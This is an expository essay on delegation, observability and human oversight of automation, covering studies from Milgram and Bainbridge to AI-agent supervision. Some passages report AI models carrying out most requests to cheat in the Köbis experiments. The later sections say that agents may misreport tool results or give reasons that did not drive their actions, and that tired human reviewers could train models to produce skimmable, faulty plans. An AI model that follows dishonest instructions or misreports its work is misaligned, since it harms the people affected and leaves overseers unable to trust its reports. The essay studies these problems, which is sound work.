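Critics have questioned how Milgram's experiments were run and what the volunteers believed. The psychologist Gina Perry found recordings in which the experimenter strayed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram had reported. In 2020 she and her colleagues published an analysis that Milgram's assistant had made of the volunteers' own accounts. Those who had fully believed that the shocks hurt tended to stop earlier. It is easier to suspect a trick when the victim is behind a wall, so doubt may explain some of the apparent effect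 of distance in the proximity results.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher dispute that the volunteers were simply obedient. They argue that people continued for as long as they identified more with the experiment's scientific purpose than with the learner. Proximity could still matter on this view, because volunteers would identify more with a learner who was closer to them. In 2014 Nick Haslam (a different psychologist), Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 volunteers, and found that proximity and the directness of the act both predicted whether volunteers continued to 450 volts.

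Milgram's experiments tested whether volunteers would do something they knew was supposed to be harmful. A reviewer of invoices or scans usually wants to stop the bad cases but doesn't know which ones they are. Bringing her closer to the people affected might make her try harder, but it won't help her identify a forged invoice unless she also learns something about that invoice.

### Blame when a machine fails

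Automated systems put a machine between a person and a result. People might hand over decisions they ought to make themselves if they, or others, blame the machine when things go wrong.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether other people shift blame away from someone who delegates a task. In their experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's bonus. For 76 people the agent was another person in the room, and for 73 it was a program built to make as many mistakes as the people did. Everyone then stated, for each possible situation, how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person responsible for their bonus.

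After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received an average of 13.0 units from others, against 8.5 for those who had relied on their own answers (p = 0.041; ten units were worth a euro). When the agent was human, those who had delegated received 8.3 units and those who had not received 7.3, which is not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines makes it easier for people to rid themselves of guilt, but they measured payments from others and did not measure how guilty people felt.

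The evidence is weaker than the two results side by side suggest. A gap that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about the same size in both. The gaps here are 4.4 and 1.0 units, a difference of 3.5 before rounding. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that difference, and so a p-value of roughly 0.2. People who delegated to a machine also received 3.2 units more after a success. That gap was not significant either, but it could mean that participants liked the choice of a machine whatever the outcome.

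When people could delegate the task to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate it to a person. That difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that people used the program to avoid responsibility. Those who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate, and in their case delegating was sensible for the person whose bonus was at stake.

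A person's sense of responsibility is also a poor guide to what they will do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens this sense, and describes research on self-driving cars. Drivers who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over, but how much in control they felt had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

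### Cheating through a machine

Larger experiments have tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll in private, report the result and earn the reported number in cents. They do this ten times, and reporting a six every time earns the most.

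In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or delegated the task to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Some chose the machine's training data from an honest set, a partly dishonest set and one in which every report was a six. Others set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the figures for those who did were very similar.

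| Who reports the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine, given only a goal | 12% to 16% |

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, quotes Zoe Rahwan, who explains such results by the "convenient moral distance" that AI creates. But honesty falls from 75% to about 15% across the three lower rows, even though the machine stands between the person and the report in all of them and the number of steps is the same. The rows differ in how plainly the person has to say that she wants to cheat.

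Köbis and colleagues make the same point in terms of deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, instead of spelling out a lie such as "if 1, report 6", can tell herself that she only stated a preference.

Vagueness can't explain the first fall, from 95% to 75%, because the written rules were explicit. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this fall. Distance could have caused it, since the machine now makes the false report, but so could the number of decisions. To cheat, people who reported for themselves had to lie after each roll, whereas one set of rules covered all ten.

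The dial may exaggerate the last drop in honesty. Participants counted as fully honest only if they turned it all the way to accuracy, and someone who set it at random would do that one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed figure. But between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as possible, far more than random settings would produce. The pattern also held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Another concern is that participants might have taken the "maximize profit" label to mean that the experimenters considered profit an acceptable aim, so that some felt permitted to cheat as well as able to deny it.

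To separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of the form of instruction, the team had 390 people write instructions in their own words for both a human agent and an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for a person and those meant for a machine (p = 0.12). In a similar test about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 83% of it and human agents 85%, a statistically reliable but small difference.

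So people cheated about as much in free text as they did with explicit rules, although free text would have let them be vague. Outside raters classed more of the instructions as dishonest, about 40%. Perhaps few people want to write an evasive request themselves, but many more will choose one that is already written. If so, the danger comes less from delegating to a machine than from controls that offer ready-made vague instructions. People didn't seek out those controls, however. In the second study, about half chose to delegate, whichever kind of instruction was available.

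The finance director who works "over the loop" uses controls of this kind. She might set the payment software to cut late payments to 2%, and the software might do so by skipping the check that goods arrived. She never asked for that, and might have refused had a colleague proposed it. A settings page that showed "at this level, about 40 invoices a month will go out without a delivery note" would make the choice explicit again.

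Extra steps protect people when someone along the way can refuse. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to AI models and to human agents, who could earn a bonus for following them. In the die-roll task, people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective warning the researchers tried was a sentence, added to the user's instructions, that forbade misreporting in that specific task.

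### When somebody else bears the loss

None of the die-rolling participants lost anything if the machine's actions led to a bad outcome for someone else. In lending, the person who makes a decision can be entirely separate from the person who bears the consequences.

The loan example used earlier shows why that might matter. Checking job histories raised a bank's profit on 100 applicants from 20 units to 46. Suppose the checks cost 10 units in total. A bank that keeps its loans then gains 16 units by checking. A bank that sells the loans and keeps only a share s of the profits and losses gains 26s − 10 units by checking, so it stops once s drops below about 38%. This assumes that buyers pay the same price either way because they can't tell whether anyone checked. If they could tell, they would pay more for checked loans, and the bank would have a reason to keep checking.

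Before the financial crisis of 2008, American lenders sold huge numbers of mortgages to be bundled into securities, a practice called securitisation. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2010) studied its effect on how carefully lenders screened borrowers by comparing loans on either side of a credit score of 620. Investors treated 620 as a rough minimum, so a loan to a borrower with 621 was easier to sell than one to a borrower with 619, even though the two borrowers were almost equally risky.

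Among loans with little documentation, those just above the credit-score cut-off that made them easier to sell defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, even though higher scores should mean fewer defaults. Keys and his co-authors concluded that lenders had screened the saleable loans less carefully. They found no such jump around a cut-off of 600 for fully documented loans, whose buyers could see most of the relevant facts. This fits the distinction between hard and soft information, because a lender that plans to sell a loan has little reason to collect information the buyer can't check.

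Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014) explain the jump at 620 differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage buyers, had advised lenders to look harder at applicants below 620. A lender that follows this advice will turn down more risky applicants below the line, so the loans it does make there will default less. The jump would therefore appear even if lenders kept all their loans.

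The two accounts make different predictions about loans that were no easier to sell above 620. Bubb and Kaufman found that among large mortgages, which Fannie and Freddie could not buy, defaults jumped at 620 although the share of loans sold did not. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. Keys, Seru and Vig had already argued in 2012 that sales mattered in the market for subprime loans with little documentation, partly because loans above 620 sold faster, so lenders carried their risk for less time.

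The jump at 620 is therefore doubtful evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. The incentive is real, but its size in practice is uncertain. After the crisis, US rules required many issuers of loan-backed securities to keep 5% of the credit risk. In the example above, a lender that bore 5% of every loss would save far less than the checks cost. A lender that had to absorb the first losses would have more reason to carry out the checks.

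### Paying people to be right

Experiments can test the same idea more cleanly by giving only some people a stake in the result. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that the AI model in the study nearly always got wrong. Some participants had AI and others did not. In each group, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got zero for "I don't know".

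In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The table gives the shares of right answers and of "I don't know" answers. The other two columns are calculated from these shares, with the payment rule applied to every group for comparison.

| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Cents per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27% | 35% | 38% | −1.1 |
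| No AI, stakes | 27% | 39% | 34% | −0.7 |
| AI, no stakes | 7% | 1% | 92% | −8.5 |
| AI, stakes | 14% | 7% | 79% | −6.5 |

The stakes doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but recovered only 2 of the 7.4 cents per question that the advice cost them. A person who wrote "I don't know" six times would have beaten every group's average.

When people could choose whether to ask the AI, having money at stake made them ask less often. In one experiment, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. Stakes had little effect on confidence in the one experiment that measured it. People with AI rated their confidence at about 75 out of 100 whether or not money was at stake, compared with 30 to 38 for people without it.

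Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this reliance can't be called sensible, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Given what they could have known, trusting a system that answers most questions well may have been reasonable, at least for those who didn't remember the film. It was less reasonable for those who did. The AI groups gave far fewer correct answers than the others, so many people must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

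In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), having a stake in the answer seems to have helped people judge when to trust an AI. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant that was deliberately set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When the AI they consulted was wrong, this group overrode it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right (92% against 88%).

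Participants who received both money and feedback were better at telling good advice from bad, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with 0.3 in the other group, so they had not merely become more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, we can't tell from their experiment which one caused the improvement.

The puzzles also differ from the film questions in that someone who doubts the answer to a puzzle can work it out again, and money gives her a reason to. With a film question, effort can't tell her the colour of a turtle she has never seen. For a reviewer such as the clerk, bearing a share of the losses from forged invoices would therefore help most if she has the order and the delivery note to compare, and little if she has only the word "matched".

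### When distance helps

Decision-makers can be too close to a result when they have a stake in one particular answer, rather than in being right. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man named Tumey because the village mayor who tried him received a $12 fee only if he convicted. For the same reason, courts keep judges away from cases involving their relatives or investments, and doctors' professional rules discourage them from treating their own families.

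A stake can also distort decisions when it covers one kind of error more fully than another. Say the clerk's employer charges her the full 10 units for every bad invoice she approves, but only a tenth of the cost of delaying an honest supplier. She then does better to reject an invoice once the chance that it is bad exceeds 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. The right threshold when everyone's costs are counted is still about 9%, so she would do less harm with clear instructions and no stake.

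Social distance can improve how people reason. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People thinking about the friend were more likely to recognise the limits of what they knew and to consider other points of view. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own case as an outsider would. The results are ratings of how people reasoned about imagined events, so they don't show that their decisions would have turned out better.

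Some reviewers need distance to keep working. Moderators for social media companies look at violent images all day, which can do lasting damage to their mental health. Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease (2020) tested screens that blur an image until the moderator chooses to reveal part of it. The best designs reduced the emotional impact without making moderators slower or less accurate. The blur is also a form of abstraction, but it is harmless here because the moderator can undo it whenever she needs to see more.

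Delegating to a machine can also make people more generous. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they made each choice at the wheel, apparently because they thought less about the immediate gain from selfishness. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar benefit in a game about avoiding a shared loss. But it also cites an experiment in which people choosing someone to divide money on their behalf tended to pick whoever gave the least away. An office could get some of the benefit by having its clerks agree on the rules for stopping a payment before they know which suppliers the rules will affect.

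## Observability: what the person can see of the system

Clerks who have agreed on rules for stopping payments still need to know whether the software follows them. Control engineers have an exact test for whether the screen shows enough for anyone to find out. They call a system observable if someone can work out its state by watching its outputs over time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960.

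In the simplest version, the state x is a list of numbers that changes in a fixed way from one reading to the next, and the display y shows some combination of them:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

A describes how the state changes and C describes what the display shows. The person watching knows A and C but can't see x.

### Finding hidden errors from a total

Suppose the invoice software keeps a list of completed payments, of which 900 are sound and 100 went to wrong account numbers. The clerk knows neither figure. Sound payments stay on the list. Each week the banks send back half of the remaining faulty ones, and the software deletes them. Then A = diag(1, 0.5), where 1 and 0.5 are the fractions of sound and faulty payments that remain on the list from one week to the next.

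If the screen shows only the number of payments that suppliers have confirmed, C = [1 0] and the number is 900 every week. It would still be 900 if there were no faulty payments or if there were 5,000, so the clerk couldn't learn anything about faulty payments from it, even after a year.

If the screen shows the total instead, C = [1 1]. The total is 1,000 in the first week and 950 in the second. The missing 50 must be half of the faulty payments, so there were 100 of those and 900 sound ones. For any two weekly totals y₁ and y₂:

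faulty = 2(y₁ − y₂)

sound = 2y₂ − y₁

This works only because the two numbers change at different rates. If the banks returned nothing, the total would stay at 1,000 and nobody could work out the split from it. Engineers test for this by writing C above CA and checking that the determinant of the resulting matrix isn't zero. Here the total passes, with a determinant of −0.5, and the count of confirmed payments fails, with a determinant of 0.

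The clerk also has to be right about how the system behaves. If she thinks the banks return only a quarter of the faulty payments each week, she will infer 200 errors from the same drop of 50. Small miscounts also matter more when the errors come back slowly. Miscounting the drop by one payment changes her estimate by 2 if half of the errors come back each week, but by 50 if only 2% do, although the system would still pass the engineers' test.

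### Readable in the time available

The formal test sets no limit on how long the calculation takes or how clever the person must be. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also require that the person on duty be able to work out the system's state in the time she has.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other readings, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, suggested that it was still open. An engineer with a few hours to study the readings could probably have worked this out, but during the accident more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak.

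Observability is different from abstraction, though the two are easy to confuse. A coarse display can leave a system observable if someone keeps the earlier readings. The total of 1,000 is an abstraction, but a person with two totals taken a week apart can work out the mix of sound and faulty payments.

Observability differs from both explanation and feedback. An explanation is an account of why the system did something, and it can be false. For example, a note beside a payment can read "account number verified" even if the check never ran. A returned payment is feedback only for the clerk who approved it, but a colleague who approved nothing can learn as much about the list from the falling total as the clerk can.

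### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a machine and to take over when something goes wrong. These two jobs are usually what is left for the operator after designers have automated everything they know how to automate. Her main subject was process plants, such as chemical works.

An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its state, made up of predictions and decisions she has already worked out. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been watching has no such picture when the alarm sounds. She must act on very little information while the plant is behaving strangely, and she is often out of practice.

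People lose attention when they monitor a system for long periods, so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean. If a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

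Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge calls "camouflage". For example, suppose a tank must supply 6 litres of water a minute, and a controller adjusts the inflow to keep the level steady. A leak starts and grows by 1 litre a minute every hour. The controller gradually raises the inflow to 10 litres a minute, the most the inlet can deliver, so the level stays steady for four hours. When it starts to fall, the leak is already 4 litres a minute. A display of the inflow next to the level would have shown the change in the first hour.

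In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot countered the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A NASA presentation on the psychology of operators cites the case as a failure to monitor a system that is normally reliable.

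Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways and monitor what they control for unusual changes. She argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace the person can follow, even when that is less efficient. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her paper draws on studies of industrial operators but doesn't test these claims.

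### Losing the picture

Later researchers called the operator's running picture situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The clerk might see that payments to one supplier have doubled, realise that the software is paying every invoice twice, and foresee that the account will be empty by Friday.

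The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing perform poorly when it fails. They may notice the failure late and then not understand what is wrong, partly because people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions they watched. The NASA presentation also lists lost skill as a cause.

Critics object that situation awareness can become a circular explanation when an operator's bad reaction is blamed on lost awareness and is also the only evidence that she lost it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately, for example by freezing a simulator before anything fails and asking people about the current situation.

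Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. When the program failed, those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. The problem was smaller when people had kept more control over the decisions. Under full automation, people knew the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to a shift from active to passive processing. If they are right, showing people all the data won't be enough for them to understand it if they don't have to use it.

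### Automation surprises

A person can be fully alert and still not know what the machine is about to do. When an automated system does something its user didn't expect, this is called an automation surprise. A common cause is a mode error, in which the user gives an instruction that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists a possible mode error in which the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, that angle gives a descent rate of about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended.

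An autopilot can surprise its crew when two of its modes look similar on the display. The crew enters a number meant for one mode, and the autopilot applies it in the other. The crew then has to notice that the aircraft is behaving differently, work out why and correct it before reaching the ground. If the two modes look plainly different, the crew can see which one is active when they enter the number, while there is still time to correct a mistake.

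### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the automation did more of the work or took over a later stage of it, where the stages in order are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value in the table means a higher degree of automation went with better results.

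| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This is called the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The two negative results are the weaker part of the evidence, since both only just passed the usual significance threshold, in one-sided tests. The method recorded whether conditions differed significantly but not by how much, so a trivial delay could count the same as a disaster. Most of the participants were students.

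The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. There the average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from a group that included two people who wrote the meta-analysis. The idea that people should keep choosing the action themselves is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the −0.90 figure is based on little evidence.

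Even if the lumberjack effect is real, less automation isn't necessarily better. Suppose more automation cuts the average loss on a day's payments from 5 units to 3 when the software works, but raises it from 50 to 90 when the software fails. The more automated system still loses less on average as long as the software fails on fewer than one day in 21.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear plant crews. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with different amounts of automated help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

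Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Software that helps crews manage faults should be useful when the plant has one. Similarly, software might make the clerk better at catching forged invoices and still leave her helpless when its own supplier list is corrupted.

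They also pointed out that the study had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and that the awareness questionnaire asked which readings mattered, not what the readings were. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so by the third or fourth scenario a crew may have been looking for one. The crews did rate their out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation.

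These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation. But control-room crews spend much of their effort preparing for plant faults, and a designer would want to know that automation didn't make those faults harder to handle. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that laboratory results can't predict how people will perform in them.

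*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, also studied a complex control task. It found that people felt their workload was lower with more automation, in both normal running and disruptions, and that their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. On this evidence, an organisation can expect more automation to help with ordinary work and perhaps with ordinary trouble. But a disruption is again different from a failure of the automation itself, so the organisation should test separately what its staff do when the automation is wrong.

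### Taking back the wheel

The out-of-the-loop problem can be timed in driving, because some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and then ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long this takes. The average was about 2.7 seconds, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds.

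Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster if they had already met a takeover in the same experiment, or if the car alerted them by sound or vibration rather than with only a visual signal or no alert. Drivers also took over faster in urgent situations, so the average is hard to interpret because it partly reflects how much of a hurry they were in. A driver who takes 10 seconds when nothing is wrong may be able to take over in 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

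In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers who could take over in their own time took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that some individuals took much longer than the means in the meta-analysis, and that collisions happen at the slow end. If takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve (one with a long tail on the slow side), a 7-second warning would seem generous to most people but be too short for about 2% of takeovers.

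The meta-analysis also measured only when drivers took control, not how well they drove afterwards. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so having her hands on the wheel is a poor sign that a driver knows what is around her.

The evidence is less clear on how much automation draws drivers' attention away from the road beforehand. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed on both how hard drivers have to concentrate and how often they look away.

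### When more information hides the state

In control theory, an extra reading can never make an observable system unobservable. An ideal decision-maker can ignore the readings she doesn't need, but a real person has to find the useful one first, and every useless one takes some of her time.

Suppose a fraud system raises 100 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and a clerk has time to check 50. If she can't tell which alerts are more likely to be real, she will find 5 frauds on average. The office then adds a rule that flags 2 more frauds but also raises 198 more false alerts. With 12 frauds among 300 alerts, the most she could find rises from 10 to 12, but the number she finds on average falls from 5 to 2.

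More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators, and suggested that computers analyse the alarms as well as sound them. If a ranking put all 12 real frauds among the clerk's first 50 alerts, she would find them all, and the new rule would be an improvement.

Hiding the less important information is riskier. Bainbridge notes that a display designed for normal conditions can conceal abnormal conditions as they develop. She recommends keeping at least one permanent source for each type of information that people can't easily derive from the others, and not making operators switch between screens in the middle of a decision.

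### Agents that work faster than people can read

An AI agent working on a long task leaves a record of its reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and the results they returned. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes to read a 20,000-word record, even if the agent produced it in five. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such records often exceed what users can follow, and that users may have no practical way to answer some questions, such as why an agent changed its plan.

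The record can also be wrong, because an agent may misreport what a tool returned or give reasons that didn't drive its actions. The agent's report that it saved a file is then like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on agents think less critically and understand less of the work, and so become worse at catching mistakes. They call their article a position paper, and the support for its claims varies. Studies and users' own reports support the claim that people tire of approving requests and take shortcuts, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had become distant from the code they had to review. As evidence of lasting mental effects, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced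 brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those findings come from a different task than checking an agent's work, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that people miss more errors.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the feedback loop that the paper argues for. Developers train AI models partly on human approval. If an alert reviewer approved 95% of sound plans and 20% of faulty but fluent ones, while a tired reviewer approved 95% and 90%, a sound plan's advantage would shrink from 75 percentage points to 5. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals would then do little to reward accuracy. The resulting model might produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. A direct test would be to train one model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones.

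Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already running. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) also points out that researchers have established the lumberjack effect and similar results only in trained operators doing well-defined work. We don't yet know whether these effects are stronger, weaker or different among the general public using generative AI.

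*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to study how people oversee agents. (Samir Passi is also an author of the position paper and of the interviews with developers, so the three are not independent.) The paper distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering the agent. An auditor needs a complete, searchable record, while someone steering the agent needs to see within seconds what it is trying to do and what it has already changed.

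Two of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would make an agent's work easier to see without adding to what people must read. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before showing its changes, so that the user can judge related actions together. Someone could also check the agent's summary against the raw log of its actions, which would expose a false claim that the code was tested.

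## Feedback: learning from results

Even if the clerk can see everything the software does, she may never find out whether her decisions were right. Suppose she approves a forged invoice in March. The real supplier asks for its money in May, the accounts department writes off the loss in July, and nobody thinks to tell her.

Feedback can fail in four ways. It can be late, like the complaint in May. It can be noisy, because careful decisions sometimes end badly and careless ones well. It can be selective, so she hears about only some mistakes. It can be impossible to trace to one decision. If a supplier stops dealing with the office after 40 late payments, she can't tell which of them drove the supplier away, or whether she, a colleague or the software caused the delays.

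When results are noisy, it can take one person years to tell whether a new method is better. Suppose the clerk receives ten bad invoices a month and finds a way of checking that raises the share she catches from 70% to 80%. If she tries each method for a month, there is a 40% chance that the new one will catch no more than the old one. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, she would need about 290 bad invoices under each method, which would take nearly five years to collect. An office with 50 such clerks could collect that many in little more than a month by pooling their records.

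### When practice makes people skilled

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The situation must offer cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

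A fire commander usually meets both conditions, because buildings tend to show signs before they collapse and the commander sees within minutes whether he read them correctly. A stock picker doesn't meet the condition about cues, because the price already reflects any useful public information. People can also develop skill from uncertain cues, as good poker players do.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could tell how each would do. He got clear feedback from the training school that his assessments were almost worthless overall, but he felt just as convinced about the next candidate.

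People can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Their example is auditors, who may be good with "hard" data such as unpaid bills but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, the clerk learns within minutes whether the figures on an invoice add up, but she may never learn whether the invoice was forged. Her justified confidence in checking sums can then carry over to judging whether invoices are genuine.

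When cues are weak, past results may be more useful for building a formula than for training someone's judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules were often wrong too, but they detected weak cues and used them consistently.

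People can also learn the wrong lesson from quick, clear feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments where this happens "wicked". In a "kind" environment, what people observe while learning closely matches what they will face when they apply the lesson. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is the hospital ward of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

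Payment software could produce the same effect. Suppose it flags a small supplier as likely to go bankrupt, so the clerk holds back the supplier's money for 90 days. The supplier runs out of cash and closes, and the warning looks correct in the office's records. The office could discover the mistake by paying some flagged suppliers on time and counting how many survive. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, argues in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) that people who build systems should make them kind, which makes the designer responsible instead of the person at the screen.

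### The beer game

Management students have played the beer game, a board game developed at MIT, for decades. Each team has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each player orders beer from the next one up the chain. An order takes three or four weeks to arrive even when the supplier has enough beer. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Players may not discuss their orders, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

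For *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, final version 1989), Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players included students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on. The benchmark in the table is the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in simulations of the game.

| Position | Average cost | Benchmark |
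|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 |

Teams spent about ten times as much as the benchmark. As stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then all the beer arrived at once. Customer demand had only doubled, but the factories' weekly orders rose from 4 cases to an average peak of 32.

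Sterman found that a short formula explained about 71% of the variation in players' orders on average:

order = L + α(S′ − S − βQ)

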